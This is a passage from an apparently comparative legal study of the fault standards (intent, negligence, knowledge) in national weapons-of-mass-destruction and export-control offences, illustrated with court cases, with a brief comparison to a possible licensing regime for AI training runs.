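Three weeks later the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the federal states, objected and called for a mediation committee of both chambers. The Bundestag's *Unterrichtung durch den Bundesrat* (1990) contains its reasons. The Bundesrat wanted to punish all grossly negligent assistance to avoid gaps in liability, and saw no convincing reason to exempt a helper whose contribution was small. It thought gross negligence was already a narrow enough standard that not every good-faith activity in civilian research would risk prosecution.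 It also called the science exemption a "fiction" that would wrongly place certain professions beyond the reach of the law.

The Bundesrat had a good point about the exemption. A consultant who lectured to weapons engineers could have claimed to be spreading scientific knowledge, and as the text was written, his carelessness would not have mattered. The argument that gross negligence is a narrow standard is weaker, because a researcher cannot be sure in advance what a court will consider seriously careless, and a prosecution that ends in an acquittal can still ruin a career. A narrower exemption, such as one for openly published work, might have met both concerns, but neither chamber proposed one in these documents.

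The chambers also disagreed about punishment. The Bundestag had set a minimum of one year for the intentional offence, and the Bundesrat wanted two. The Bundesrat noted that, with a one-year minimum, the only change from the existing law on all war weapons would be a maximum of fifteen years instead of ten. It also wanted to drop a separate, harsher penalty for using the weapons, because the conditions for it could hardly ever be established.

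The Bundesrat won on all these points. The Bundestag's *Beschlußempfehlung des Ausschusses nach Artikel 77 des Grundgesetzes* (1990) records that on 12 September 1990 the mediation committee proposed the two-year minimum, deleted the harsher penalty and replaced the disputed subsection with one that had neither the limit nor the exemption. The proposal was on the Bundestag's agenda a week later, according to the Bundestag's *Plenarprotokoll 11/225* (1990). The committee's wording became law, and subsection 3 still had the same wording in 2017.

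The definition of a weapon still gives German scientists some protection. The weapons list annexed to the *Kriegswaffenkontrollgesetz* (1961) excludes substances and organisms that serve civil purposes or scientific, medical or industrial research. A microbiologist who grows a pathogen for a vaccine therefore does not hold a weapon. The exclusion is less useful to her if she teaches a technique to a visitor who later makes a weapon with it, because the weapon is then the visitor's. In that case, the requirement of gross negligence protects her.

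In May 1990, the month before the Bundestag's vote, the US Congress addressed the same concern differently. It passed the biological weapons offence with a declaration that nothing in the act was "intended to restrain or restrict peaceful scientific research or development". This declaration was enough because the offence required knowledge, so carelessness alone could not make a scientist guilty.

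### Intent only in Austria

Section 177a of the Austrian Criminal Code punishes making, importing, exporting, acquiring, possessing or passing on nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons with one to ten years in prison (text as of July 2025 in JUSLINE's *§ 177a StGB Herstellung und Verbreitung von Massenvernichtungswaffen*). The basic offence doesn't specify a mental state and has no negligence version, so the Code's default rule applies and only intentional conduct is criminal. Austrian law, like German law, counts conditional intent as intent.

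The definition covers only weapons that are both "intended and suitable" for mass destruction, so a small amount of poison meant to kill one person would probably fall outside the section, leaving the case to ordinary homicide law. The US chemical weapons definition has no such threshold.

Austria increases the sentence according to what the offender knows. The range rises to five to fifteen years if she knows that the weapons are to go to an area where war has broken out or is about to, and to ten to twenty years, or life, if she knows that someone is going to use them. Knowledge in the Austrian Code means being certain of a fact, so a chemist who merely thinks it possible that her customer will use the gas, and accepts this, is guilty of the basic offence and faces at most ten years.

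The difference between suspicion and certainty matters more in Austria than in any of the other four countries. German judges can consider it in sentencing, but the German section does not formally distinguish a person who accepts the risk from one who is certain. In Austria, the most serious penalties depend on what the accused knew about other people's plans, which is hard for prosecutors to prove when those people are abroad.

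### Silence in the UK Biological Weapons Act

The UK's *Biological Weapons Act 1974* makes it an offence to develop, make, store, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins if their type and quantity have "no justification" for peaceful purposes. Section 1(1) does not mention a mental state, and the maximum sentence is life imprisonment. The English presumption that an offence requires a guilty mind should apply with more force here than under the Chemical Weapons Act, because the 1974 Act has no defence of ignorance to suggest that Parliament displaced it. A laboratory manager who inherits a freezer containing an unlabelled vial of anthrax is therefore probably innocent until she learns what the vial holds.

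It is less clear whether the accused must also realise that the quantity is unjustified. Whether a stock is justified is a matter of judgement, and a court would probably decide it for itself rather than accept the accused's opinion. If so, someone who sincerely believes that he needs a litre of botulinum toxin for private research has no defence, even though the prosecution must prove that he knew what he had.

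In December 2001 the UK Parliament added a transfer offence to the Biological Weapons Act 1974 and specified the mental state it requires, which it had not done in section 1(1). A person who transfers an agent commits the offence if the agent is likely to be kept or used for non-peaceful purposes and she "knows or has reason to believe" this. A supplier who suspected nothing can therefore be guilty if the facts she had gave her reason to believe it. This supports the view that section 1(1) requires actual knowledge, since Parliament stated a lower standard when it wanted one. But the 2001 wording is weak evidence of what Parliament meant in 1974, because it was written twenty-seven years later.

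The Act is strictest on company officers. If a company commits the offence and this is "attributable to any negligence" on the part of a director, manager or secretary, that person is guilty of the same offence and also faces up to life imprisonment. The company must have committed the offence first, and under section 1(1) that probably requires knowledge by someone senior enough for the law to treat their knowledge as the company's. Even so, a careless director of a British laboratory risks, on paper, a far heavier sentence than a careless Swiss scientist who makes the weapon herself. In England and Wales no prosecution can begin without the Attorney General's consent, so the harshest applications of the rule are unlikely.

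The UK has different fault rules for chemical and biological weapons. Under the Chemical Weapons Act 1996, the accused's own purpose decides whether an object is a weapon, and she must raise or prove her ignorance. Under the Biological Weapons Act 1974, the purpose test is objective, and the prosecution probably has to prove knowledge. For some substances, prosecutors can choose between the Acts. Ricin, a poison from castor beans, is both a toxin under the BWC and a listed chemical under the CWC, so a person who keeps a jar of it may come under both Acts. She is better off under the 1974 Act if she did not know what the jar held, but probably better off under the 1996 Act if she knew and had an honest but foolish reason for keeping it.

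### Seven other countries

None of the seven countries in the next table uses the German and Swiss model for its main weapons offences. Most leave the fault standard to a default rule, as Austria and the UK do.

| Country | Fault words in the main offences | Standard for the nature of the object |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | The Criminal Code fills any gap | Recklessness |
| New Zealand | "Intentionally or recklessly" for chemical weapons; none for biological weapons | Recklessness for chemical weapons; a presumed guilty mind for biological ones |
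| Canada | None | A guilty mind, provided that courts see a true crime |
| India | None, apart from "unlawfully" | A presumed guilty mind |
| Singapore | Largely none | A presumed guilty mind |
| Japan | None | Intent, including conditional intent |
| China | None | Intent, including conditional intent |

Australia and New Zealand come closest to a middle position between knowledge and negligence. Both accept recklessness for chemical weapons offences, so a prosecutor need not prove that the trader knew her drum was a chemical weapon, but a trader who never thought about the risk is not guilty.

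New Zealand, like the UK, treats the two kinds of weapon differently, seemingly because of the age of the statutes. Its ban on biological weapons is a short clause in the 1987 act that made the country a nuclear-free zone. Its chemical weapons offence, which states the required mental state, comes from a 1996 act that Parliament wrote specifically to implement the CWC.

Canada, India and Singapore inherited the English approach, so their courts have to supply the mental element where the statutes omit it. A Canadian court would almost certainly treat making a nerve agent as a true crime rather than a public-welfare offence. India's Weapons of Mass Destruction Act of 2005 covers biological and chemical weapons in the same section, with prison terms from five years to life. Indian courts are unlikely to convict without proof of a guilty mind when the penalties are this severe, although the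 word "unlawfully" does not by itself require it.

In Japan and China, much as in Austria, the intent requirement comes from the criminal code. Article 38 of Japan's Penal Code excludes punishment for unintentional acts unless a law specially provides for it. China prosecutes through Article 125 of its Criminal Law, a general offence of illegally making, trading in, transporting or storing poisonous substances or pathogens in a way that endangers public security. The penalty ranges from three years in prison to death. Under Article 14 of the same law, a person acts intentionally if she knows that her act will have harmful consequences and either wants them or lets them happen. Chinese lawyers call the second form indirect intent, and it is roughly equivalent to conditional intent in Germany.

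### Why the standards diverged

Some of the variation comes from countries' default rules on fault and has little to do with weapons. If a statute doesn't specify a fault standard, the offence requires intent in Austria, Japan and China, while in Britain and Canada the courts later determine the standard. Two statutes that don't specify a fault standard can therefore differ even if their drafters had the same policy on fault or no policy at all.

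Where legislatures did choose, they seem to have had different offenders in mind. The German law of 1990 responded to companies and technicians who supplied projects abroad. Such people rarely share the buyer's purpose and can usually say that they did not know it, so a statute that required intent would have missed many of them. According to a paper on the tightened controls in the Bundestag's records, doubtful cases also had to be decided in favour of export control. The American and British amendments of late 2001 came after terrorist attacks. Congress was worried about people who kept pathogens without good reason, and it made them easier to convict by no longer requiring a hostile purpose, while still requiring knowledge. Only the German documents explain the reasons at any length. For the other countries, the motive is an inference from the dates and the wording.

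Drafters also copied treaty language almost verbatim, taking the "no justification" test in the UK's 1974 Act from Article I of the BWC and the American definition of a chemical weapon from Article II of the CWC. Both treaties define what states may not have, and neither was written as a criminal statute, so legislatures that borrowed the words had to decide whether to add a mental element. Congress added "knowingly", but Parliament added no mental element in 1974.

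The countries differ most in how they punish carelessness. A person who should have known better but did not faces up to one year in prison in Switzerland, three years in Germany, five years in the US (only for failing to notice that a recipient was unregistered) and life in the UK (for transferring a biological agent). The main offences in Austria, Japan and China do not cover carelessness.

The standards are closer than their names suggest for anyone who suspected something, because conditional intent, recklessness and the American rule on deliberate blindness can all lead to a conviction. The laws differ most over traders who noticed nothing, who are also the most likely to be ordinary businesses with no interest in weapons.

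## Fault standards in export and licensing offences

A trader who exports thiodiglycol without a licence commits an offence even if her buyer uses it to make ink. The offence is exporting without permission, so the prosecutor usually doesn't have to prove anything about weapons. States rely mainly on offences of this kind to meet Resolution 1540's demand for controls on exports, transit and brokering (arranging a sale between two other countries). These offences are also the closest existing model for a law on unlicensed AI training, under which a prosecutor would have to prove that a developer trained a model without permission, but not that the model was going to harm anyone.

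Export laws have more similar fault standards than the weapons laws do. The UK, the Netherlands, Germany and the US all divide unlicensed exports into a minor breach that requires little or no fault and a serious one that requires intent or something close to it. They differ in how they punish the minor breach and in what the exporter must have known to commit the serious one.

### Two steps in the UK

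Section 68 of the UK's Customs and Excise Management Act 1979 covers exports of goods. Subsection (1), as reproduced in *Part V Control of Exportation* (2016), has no wording that requires fault. If goods leave the country contrary to a prohibition, the exporter and any agent involved each face a fine of up to three times the value of the goods or £1,000, whichever is greater. Subsection (2) applies to anyone "knowingly concerned" in the export "with intent to evade" the prohibition, and carries a prison sentence.

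The serious offence requires more fault but also covers more people. A salesman or middleman is not the exporter and may not be his agent, so he may fall outside subsection (1). He is still guilty under subsection (2) if he knew about the scheme and intended to evade the prohibition.

The maximum sentence under subsection (2) is ten years for goods that the Export Control Order 2008 controls, including chemicals, and Bauer gives the same figure for the UK. The printed subsection gives seven years, or fourteen for nuclear material, but an editorial note to the *Customs and Excise Management Act 1979* (1979) records that article 42 of the Order modified the penalty from April 2009.

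The Order repeats the two steps for software, technology and brokering, and adds a middle step for weapons of mass destruction. The table follows the December 2020 text in *Part 6 Offences, Enforcement and Penalties* (2020).

| Conduct | Fault required | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a prohibition | None stated | £1,000 fine |
| Breaking a prohibition that applies because of a possible weapons use | The person has been informed of the use, is aware of it or has grounds for suspecting it | 2 years |
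| Being concerned in a prohibited activity | Knowledge, and intent to evade the prohibition | 10 years |
| Making a false statement to obtain a licence | Knowledge or recklessness | 2 years |
| Breaking a licence condition | None stated | 2 years |

The last row is odd because, on paper, a company that carelessly breaks a condition of its licence risks a heavier sentence than one that carelessly sends out controlled software with no licence at all. The presumption in English law that an offence requires a guilty mind may reduce this difference. The difference may also be justified, because a licence holder has the conditions in writing and so has little excuse for not knowing them.

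The Order reverses the burden of proof on one point. A person who supplies certain goods to an embargoed destination is not guilty of the minor offence if she can show that she did not know, and had no reason to suppose, that the goods were going there.

Many careless breaches never reach a court, because HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC) can accept a payment, called a compound settlement, instead of prosecuting. One condition for a settlement, according to *NTE 2025/31* (2025), is that the breach was inadvertent or came from weak internal controls. In September 2025 an unnamed exporter paid £620,515 for sending military goods abroad without a licence. *Notice to exporters 2026/17* (2026) announced in July 2026 that Airbus Operations had paid £6,409,388 for failing to keep the records its licences required.

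Fault therefore still matters when the wording of an offence does not mention it, but officials assess it when they decide whether to settle, and a judge may never have to consider it. The public can see some of the results in HMRC's *Businesses agreeing to a compound settlement for strategic export and sanction offences*, which gives details of the settlements. For trade sanctions, the Office of Trade Sanctions Implementation can also impose civil penalties on a strict liability basis, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs.

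### Grading by intent in the Netherlands

The Dutch Economic Offences Act lists rules from many other laws, including those on exports of strategic goods, and sets the penalties for breaking them. A breach is a crime if the offender acted intentionally and otherwise a contravention, which is a lesser offence. For strategic goods, the maximum is six years in prison for the crime and one year of detention, a lighter form of custody, for the contravention. The prosecutor does not have to prove fault for a contravention, but a court will not punish a defendant who was entirely blameless. According to Bauer, Dutch prosecutors usually rely on this Act for export cases, and the penalties can include temporarily closing a company.

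Dutch law requires intent to commit the act, but not knowledge that it is unlawful. Suppose the trader knows that her drum holds thiodiglycol and ships it without realising that she needs a licence. She has committed the crime in the Netherlands, but probably only the minor offence in the UK, because she can hardly intend to evade a prohibition she has never heard of. Both countries reserve their heavier penalties for "intent", but their laws treat this mistake differently, and it is one of the most common an exporter can make.

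### Germany after the reforms of 2013 and 2026

Until 2013, certain unlicensed exports from Germany were criminal only if they seriously endangered the country's external relations. Prosecutors usually proved this with a statement from the Foreign Office, a practice that lawyers criticised and the federal court had to review. The 2013 reform replaced this condition with a grading of offences by fault. According to Bauer, intentional breaches carry criminal penalties and negligent breaches carry administrative ones, with an exception for embargoes.

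Germany's *Foreign Trade and Payments Act* (2024) sets a prison term of three months to five years for intentionally exporting listed dual-use goods (goods with both civilian and military uses) without a licence. The minimum rises to one year if the offender acts to earn a continuing income or as a member of a gang, and to two years if both apply. The Act states no upper limit for these aggravated forms, so the general German maximum of fifteen years applies. Negligent export is not a crime but carries an administrative fine of up to €500,000.

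The exception for embargoes was narrower than Bauer's summary suggests. It applied only to gross negligence involving military goods, and the maximum sentence was three years. A company that carelessly sent dual-use goods to a sanctioned country still faced only an administrative fine.

That changed on 6 February 2026 through an amending act, the *Gesetz zur Anpassung von Straftatbeständen und Sanktionen bei Verstößen gegen restriktive Maßnahmen* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), which parliament passed to implement an EU directive on sanctions crimes. A grossly negligent breach of EU sanctions on trading in or brokering listed dual-use goods now carries up to three years in prison or a fine. The government explained in the bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Anpassung von Straftatbeständen und Sanktionen bei Verstößen* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2025), that it had mostly kept to what the directive required.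 The act left the rules for ordinary licensing breaches unchanged.

Whether a trader is criminally liable can therefore depend on the destination. A trader who ships thiodiglycol without a licence because she ignored obvious warnings about what the drum held normally faces an administrative fine, but she can now be imprisoned if EU sanctions ban the sale to the buyer's country.

The Bundesgesetzblatt text also removed a small allowance for ignorance of the law. Previously, a person who did not know about a new EU sanction went unpunished for breaking it within two working days of its publication. Such a person must now rely on the Criminal Code's general rules on mistake.

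Two other parts of the *Foreign Trade and Payments Act* are relevant to any licensing system. The Act treats an exporter who obtained a licence by threats, bribery or false information as having no licence. The authorities also do not pursue certain negligent breaches, such as faulty reports, if the company found the breach through its own checks, reported it and took steps to prevent another. This exemption does not cover carelessly exporting dual-use goods without a licence, although an incentive to report that offence would arguably be more useful.

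### Willfulness in the US

The US Export Control Reform Act of 2018 punishes willful violations with up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The prosecutor must show that the exporter knew her conduct was unlawful, but not that she knew which regulation she was breaking. The Commerce Department can also impose a civil penalty without proving fault. The maximum is the greater of $300,000, a figure that rises with inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. The department can also revoke her licences and bar her from exporting.

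A trader who did not realise she needed a licence therefore commits no crime in the US, but she may still pay a large penalty. The American system resembles the British one here, despite the different labels. Its maximum sentence is twice as long, and its no-fault penalty is civil, whereas the British one is a criminal conviction. Whether the penalty is civil or criminal matters to a company that would lose government contracts or a banking licence if convicted of any offence.

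US law thus requires more than knowledge of the facts for an export crime, although such knowledge is enough for a chemical weapons crime. The difference is justified because anyone who knowingly makes a nerve agent can be expected to realise that the law forbids it, but nobody can tell by looking at a pump that it is on a control list. A FLOP threshold, which limits the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, is much more like a control list than a ban on nerve agents.

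However, a willfulness standard rewards people who don't read the rules. The civil penalty partly corrects this if it is large enough to matter to the company.

### Singapore, Malaysia and Hong Kong

In a trans-shipment port, the people who handle a controlled item are often freight forwarders who neither buy nor sell it, never open the container, and may know only what is in the shipping documents. Bauer found no standard international definitions of transit, trans-shipment or brokering. The EU treats trans-shipment as a form of transit or as part of an export, while some other jurisdictions give it a separate legal status.

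Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act requires a permit for the export, trans-shipment and transit of controlled goods. The wording of the basic offence doesn't mention a mental state, and a first conviction carries up to two years in prison. The courts have to decide whether the English presumption of a guilty mind still applies to a law meant to make traders check. The Act also covers unlisted goods if the authorities have notified the person of a likely weapons use, or if the person knows of one or has reasonable grounds to suspect one.

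Hong Kong's Import and Export Ordinance requires a licence to import or export strategic goods, and trading without one carries up to seven years in prison. A separate ordinance prohibits a person from providing services that she believes or suspects, on reasonable grounds, may assist a weapons programme. An accountant or shipping broker with such a belief or suspicion can therefore commit an offence without handling the goods.

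Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act of 2010 has the most severe penalty of the three. In 2013 Bauer recorded that the Act included the death penalty for breaches that cause a death. The Act seems to reserve this penalty for people who intended an unlawful export, but they need not have intended the death. Malaysia abolished mandatory death sentences in 2023, but the reform still let judges impose death where a statute makes it optional.

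### Catch-all controls

No control list can include everything a weapons workshop might need, so many countries add a catch-all control, which requires a licence for unlisted goods if the exporter knows or suspects that they are for weapons. In the offences described so far, the duty is fixed (do not export this chemical without a licence), and the exporter's state of mind bears on whether she is guilty of breaching it. Under a catch-all, the duty itself may not arise until she knows or suspects that the goods are for weapons.

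Under Article 4 of the EU's dual-use regulation, Regulation 2021/821, an exporter needs a licence for unlisted goods if the national authority informs her that they are or may be intended for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. If she is herself "aware" that they are intended for such a use, she must notify the authority and wait for it to decide whether she needs a licence. Member states may also require a licence when she has grounds for suspecting such a use. Bauer had already noted in 2013, under an earlier version of the regulation, that this option widened the differences between national penal laws.

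Suppose the trader sells an ordinary stainless-steel mixing vessel. The EU list covers vessels made of or lined with highly corrosion-resistant materials, such as titanium and glass, so hers is not listed. The table compares two member states, one that applies only the common EU rule and one that has added the rule on suspicion. In each case she ships the vessel without contacting anyone first.

| What she has been told or has noticed | Common EU rule only | Suspicion rule added |
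|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | Lawful | Lawful |
| The buyer also wants gas masks, and asks her to leave his name off the crate | Lawful | Offence |
| The buyer's engineer tells her that the vessel is for making nerve agent | Offence | Offence |
| The authority writes that the vessel may be intended for a weapons programme | Offence | Offence |

The laws differ in the second row, where the vessel, the buyer and the trader's thoughts are the same in both countries, but only one country required her to do anything. Germany is in the first group because the offence in section 18(5) of the *Foreign Trade and Payments Act* refers to the EU rules on being informed and being aware, but leaves out the option on suspicion. The UK was in the second group while it was a member of the EU, since its 2008 Order covers a person who "has grounds for suspecting" a weapons use. During those years, an exporter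 could lawfully send the vessel from Hamburg in circumstances where sending it from Hull would have been an offence.

Replacing awareness with grounds for suspicion also lowers the fault standard more than it seems to, because the new wording, like "reason to suspect" in the UK Chemical Weapons Act, can cover an exporter who suspected nothing. A member state can therefore bring something close to negligence into its export law without amending its criminal code or using the word "negligence".

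A separate negligence offence adds little to a catch-all rule that applies only when the exporter is aware of the weapons use. Germany punishes negligent breaches of its catch-all rules with an administrative fine, but an exporter who failed to notice the weapons use had no duty to notify anyone and so breached no rule. The fine covers less carelessness than the term "negligence" may suggest, because it can apply only to an exporter who knew of the weapons use and then made a mistake, for example by letting the warehouse dispatch the vessel before the authority had replied.

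Strict liability has a similarly limited effect. American export rules also require a licence for unlisted goods that the exporter knows are for chemical or biological weapons, and knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that they are. The Commerce Department can generally impose a civil penalty without proving fault, but in these cases it must prove that knowledge, because an exporter without it did not need a licence. For a criminal conviction, the prosecutor must prove that the exporter knew about the use and knew that the export was unlawful.

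Catch-alls also affect how much an exporter chooses to find out. Under an awareness rule, a cautious lawyer might advise the trader not to ask about the gas masks, since an honest answer could create a duty. A court may treat ignorance as awareness, but only if it finds that the ignorance was deliberate. A suspicion rule removes most of the incentive not to ask. The British version also gave exporters a reason to ask, by exempting those who made all reasonable enquiries and satisfied themselves that the goods were not for weapons.

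A letter from the authority also solves the problem of proof, because nobody then needs to infer what the exporter knew. But the authority must first discover the risk, and it must send the letter to the right person. EU duties fall mainly on the "exporter", who may not be the person in the company who knows about the buyer. The German Act deals with part of this problem by treating a person who exports through someone else as the exporter if that person knows about the weapons use.

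Not asking how listed goods will be used carries less legal risk for a broker than for an exporter. An exporter of listed goods needs a licence whatever she knows. Under the EU regulation, a broker who arranges a sale of the same goods between two countries outside the EU needs a licence only if the authority has informed him of a weapons use. If he is himself aware of such a use, he must notify the authority.

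### The survey of penalties, updated to 2026

Bauer's 2013 paper contains the most quoted comparison of European export penalties, with maximum prison sentences ranging from 12 months in Ireland to 15 years in Germany. Most of the figures came from European Commission surveys of 2005 and 2006, so some were already old when the paper appeared.

| Country | Maximum in Bauer's survey | Maximum in 2026 |
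|---|---|---|
| Germany | 15 years | 15 years for aggravated offences; 5 for an ordinary intentional one |
| UK | 10 years; 14 for nuclear exports | The same, though the UK has left the EU |
| Netherlands | 6 years | 6 years |
| Ireland | 12 months | 5 years |

The Irish figure was the most misleading, because Ireland's Control of Exports Act 2008 had raised the maximum to five years before Bauer wrote. The act that replaced it in 2023 kept that level. The German figure applies only to offenders who act for a continuing income or as part of a gang. For an ordinary intentional offence, maximum sentences in these four countries range from five to ten years, a much narrower range than the one to fifteen years that the survey suggests. Bauer's figures for Sweden (six years) and Slovenia (five) also fall within the narrower range.

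Austria shows how quickly such a survey can go out of date. An older foreign trade act, reproduced in JUSLINE's *§ 37 AussHG Gerichtlich strafbare Handlungen*, punished unlicensed exports with up to two years in prison and had a separate offence for negligence. Austria replaced that act in 2011. In the newer act, also on JUSLINE, *§ 79 AußWG 2011 Gerichtlich strafbare Handlungen im Verkehr mit Drittstaaten* (2011) covers unlicensed trade with countries outside the EU. *§ 81 AußWG 2011 Gerichtlich strafbare Handlungen im Zusammenhang mit Chemikalien* (2011) covers controlled chemicals and goods that fall under the BWC, with a maximum sentence of three years. A 2026 draft, the Austrian Parliament's *Textgegenüberstellung*, would rename the act the Security Export Act and rearrange its licensing rules.

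Maximum prison terms also leave out companies, which carry out most exports. The UK, the Netherlands and Slovenia can prosecute a company, while Germany cannot and relies on administrative fines and confiscation. Germany's 2026 act raised the maximum fine on a company to €40 million for an intentional breach of EU sanctions. The same maximum applies if a manager intentionally or negligently failed to supervise staff and proper supervision would have prevented the breach or made it much harder, even though the manager's negligence is not itself a crime.

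## What the fault standard changed in court

A different fault standard would probably not have changed the verdict in most decided cases. Exporters who falsified documents or shipped through front companies showed that they knew the trade was illegal, and they would have been guilty under almost any standard. The standard mattered when the accused could plausibly deny knowing, for example, that officials had refused a licence or what the buyer wanted the goods for. Even then, the result often depended on how the law defined the weapon or whether officials could prove they had given a warning.

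### Knowledge divided within a company

The standard made the clearest difference in *R v A. M. Castle* (2001). A. M. Castle & Co., a British firm that made and sold alloys, applied for a licence to export aluminium to Pakistan. The Department of Trade and Industry refused because a weapons programme might use it. The firm shipped the metal anyway in January 2001.

According to Bauer, prosecutors considered charging three people with the serious export offence but could charge none. The offence requires knowledge and an intent to evade the prohibition. The salesman made the sale, but there was no proof that anyone had shown him the refusal letter. The managing director received the department's warning but did not act as the exporter. The middleman only introduced the Pakistani buyer to the firm. The reasons for not charging the director and the middleman are not fully convincing, because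 the offence also covers people who are not the exporter. Presumably prosecutors could not prove that the director knew the sale was going ahead, or that the middleman knew of the refusal.

The company pleaded guilty to the no-fault offence, and the court fined it £1,000 and ordered it to pay £1,000 in costs. The maximum fine depends on the value of the goods, so the court could almost certainly have imposed a larger one.

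A negligence offence might have caught the director, who knew about the refusal and should have made sure that his sales staff did too. German law comes close to this, because a senior manager at an exporting company is personally responsible for its exports. *Detecting, Investigating and Prosecuting Export Control Violations* (Bauer and Bromley, 2019) concludes from a 2019 trial over pistols that reached Colombia that a German court can convict this manager just for failing to prevent an illegal export. The trial only weakly supports that conclusion, because the three executives confessed in return for lighter penalties, so the court had little reason to examine what each had known.

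### What refusals and warnings prove

Refusals and warnings are often the best evidence of knowledge, if prosecutors can prove who received them and when. The table draws on Bauer, on Bauer and Bromley, and on Bauer and Wetter, in *Comparing Sanctions and Prosecutions Related to Export Control Violations in the EU*.

| Accused and goods | What officials had told the accused | Result |
|---|---|---|
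| Hans-Werner Truppel (Germany), aluminium tubes for North Korea | They refused a licence and warned him that exporting without one was a crime | Four years in prison |
| Director of a British company (2011), switchgear | They had refused him a licence for similar goods | 12 months, suspended, and 250 hours of unpaid work |
| Euroturbine and its director (Netherlands, 2019), gas turbine parts for Iran | They refused licences and sent a formal notice under the catch-all rule | €500,000 fine for the company; 12 months for the director, 11 of them suspended |
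| Rudolf Mayer (Germany, 2013), valves for an Iranian reactor | They wrote and telephoned informally about Iran's attempts to buy goods | Three-year sentence and a €106,000 fine |
| Henk Slebos (Netherlands, 2005), bearings for Pakistan | They prohibited the sale, but the court could not establish that they had told him promptly | Acquittal on this charge |

Truppel's conduct after the refusal probably damaged his defense as much as the refusal itself. He told the company storing the tubes that they were going back to the UK, then had them loaded onto a ship bound for China. After that lie, he could hardly argue that he had misunderstood the refusal.

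Slebos had exported dual-use goods to Pakistan for more than twenty years without ever applying for a licence. The charge over the bearings relied on the catch-all rule, under which he needed a licence only if the government had told him he did. He apparently did not deny sending the bearings, and Dutch ministries had been warning him about other sales since the 1970s. The court still acquitted him on this charge because the government had not notified him in time, so he had no duty to get a licence. A lower fault standard would not have helped the prosecution. The court convicted him on five other counts.

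Germany's courts were less strict about the form of a warning. Mayer and his co-defendants argued that the export office had never formally told them they needed a licence, but the Federal Court of Justice held that the informal letters and calls were enough. Mayer had also told the office that he had received no relevant inquiries, although he had already signed contracts to supply the valves. The office relied on that answer when it decided not to send a formal letter, which weakened his complaint that it had not sent one.

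The Iranian buyer in Mayer's case also obtained valves from an Indian company through Turkey. Indian investigators concluded that the company had broken no Indian law, because it did not know the valves would go on to Iran. The two results are not clear evidence that the countries' laws differ, because the facts differed too. Mayer had received warnings and given a false answer, and nothing similar is on record for the Indian company.

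### Proving what the goods were for

Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman, sold thiodiglycol, the same chemical as the trader in the earlier examples. He supplied Iraq with at least 1,160 tonnes of it between 1980 and 1988, according to Disarmament Insight (2009), and Iraq used mustard gas against Kurdish towns. Dutch prosecutors could not charge him with an export offence because, as Bauer explains, his early exports were legal at the time, his later ones did not leave from the Netherlands, and Dutch law did not yet control brokering. They instead charged him with complicity in genocide and war crimes, and both charges depended on what he had known.

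The courts convicted Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes because he had intentionally provided the means for the gas attacks. According to the International Crimes Database's *Public Prosecutor v. Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat*, they acquitted him of complicity in genocide because the prosecution had not proved he knew that the regime would use the chemical to destroy the Kurdish population. Both charges concerned the same sales, and the verdicts differed only because knowing about the gas was enough for complicity in war crimes but not for complicity in genocide.

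The trial court sentenced van Anraat to 15 years. The appeal court raised this to 17 because he had acted out of greed and had kept selling the chemical knowing that Iraq was turning it into mustard gas, according to Opinio Juris' *Dutch Court Concludes Anfal Campaign Wasn't Genocide* (2007). In 2009 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction but cut the sentence by six months because of delay. It inferred his intent partly from his remaining Iraq's only supplier after the 1988 attack on Halabja, which killed 5,000 people, according to JURIST's *Netherlands high court upholds conviction of Saddam chemical weapons supplier* (2009). His sales after the attack cannot prove what he knew before it, but they make it hard to believe that knowing would have stopped him.

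A German case shows that believing a particular shipment is harmless may do little to help an accused. The head of a tritium laboratory at a Max Planck institute helped a German company send tritium, a gas used in hydrogen bombs, to Pakistan. He believed that this consignment of 0.8 grams was for testing equipment and was too small to be dangerous, since he understood that a bomb needed about 100 grams. But he knew that Pakistan's purchases served a nuclear weapons programme, and that officials would never have licensed the export if they had been told the truth.

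Germany's Federal Court of Justice, BGH (1992), upheld the scientist's conviction for assisting an attempted unlicensed export of war weapons. The law classified tritium as a weapon by its function, not its quantity, so his belief about the small amount was irrelevant. The company had obtained export licences by giving a false purpose, and the scientist argued that the licensing office had handled the application wrongly. The court held that an official error was no defence for someone who knew the true purpose, though it reduced his sentence. His suspended sentence of 13 months also covered a separate offence.

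German courts decided two more cases in 2009 that show different ways to prove intent. In the first, a businessman sent graphite that can be used in missiles to Iran through Turkey and declared it as a lower grade that needed no licence. The false grade was strong evidence that he knew the licensing threshold. The court sentenced him to six years in prison and ordered him to forfeit €705,000.

The second case concerned high-speed cameras and special detonators that could be used to develop nuclear warheads. The court dismissed some charges because it could not establish that Iran had a nuclear weapons programme. It still convicted the accused of attempting to support the development of nuclear weapons and attempting to broker a sale that an embargo prohibited. The first of these charges probably succeeded because an attempt depends on what the accused believed and intended, so the prosecution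 did not have to prove that the programme existed. He received a suspended sentence of 22 months and a €5,000 fine.

The accused had more success in *R v Semsarilar* (2012). British officials stopped a consignment of American carbon fibre on its way through the UK to Iran. The exporter was abroad, so prosecutors charged his British agent under the customs act. The agent said the fibre was for tennis rackets, and the jury acquitted him. British juries give no reasons, but the most likely explanation is that if he sincerely believed this, he may not have intended to evade any prohibition. Prosecutors might still have obtained a fine under the no-fault offence.

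### Poisons for private use

The first person convicted under the UK's Biological Weapons Act was Kuntal Patel, a graphic designer in London whose case had no connection to a weapons programme. In December 2013 she paid about £950 in bitcoin for abrin, a plant toxin with no known antidote. An American dealer hid it in a candle and sent it to her friend's address. She found the glass broken, panicked and threw the package away, but later tried to buy more. American investigators alerted the British police, who recovered and decrypted her messages to the dealer, according to the Newham Recorder.

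A jury acquitted Kuntal Patel of attempting to murder her mother but convicted her of acquiring the toxin (NDTV, *Indian-Origin Woman Jailed Over 'Breaking Bad-Inspired' Murder Plot*, 2014). In *R v Kuntal Patel* (2014), the sentencing judge, Singh, found that she had been contemplating either suicide or killing her mother. The prosecution did not have to prove which, because the offence depends on whether a peaceful purpose justified having the toxin. Singh sentenced her to three years because of strong personal mitigation, including a long period of abuse.

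The case leaves open which mental state the Act requires, because Patel had already pleaded guilty to attempting to obtain the same abrin and so had admitted that she meant to get it. The parties apparently disputed only whether she had received any, since nobody ever found the package.

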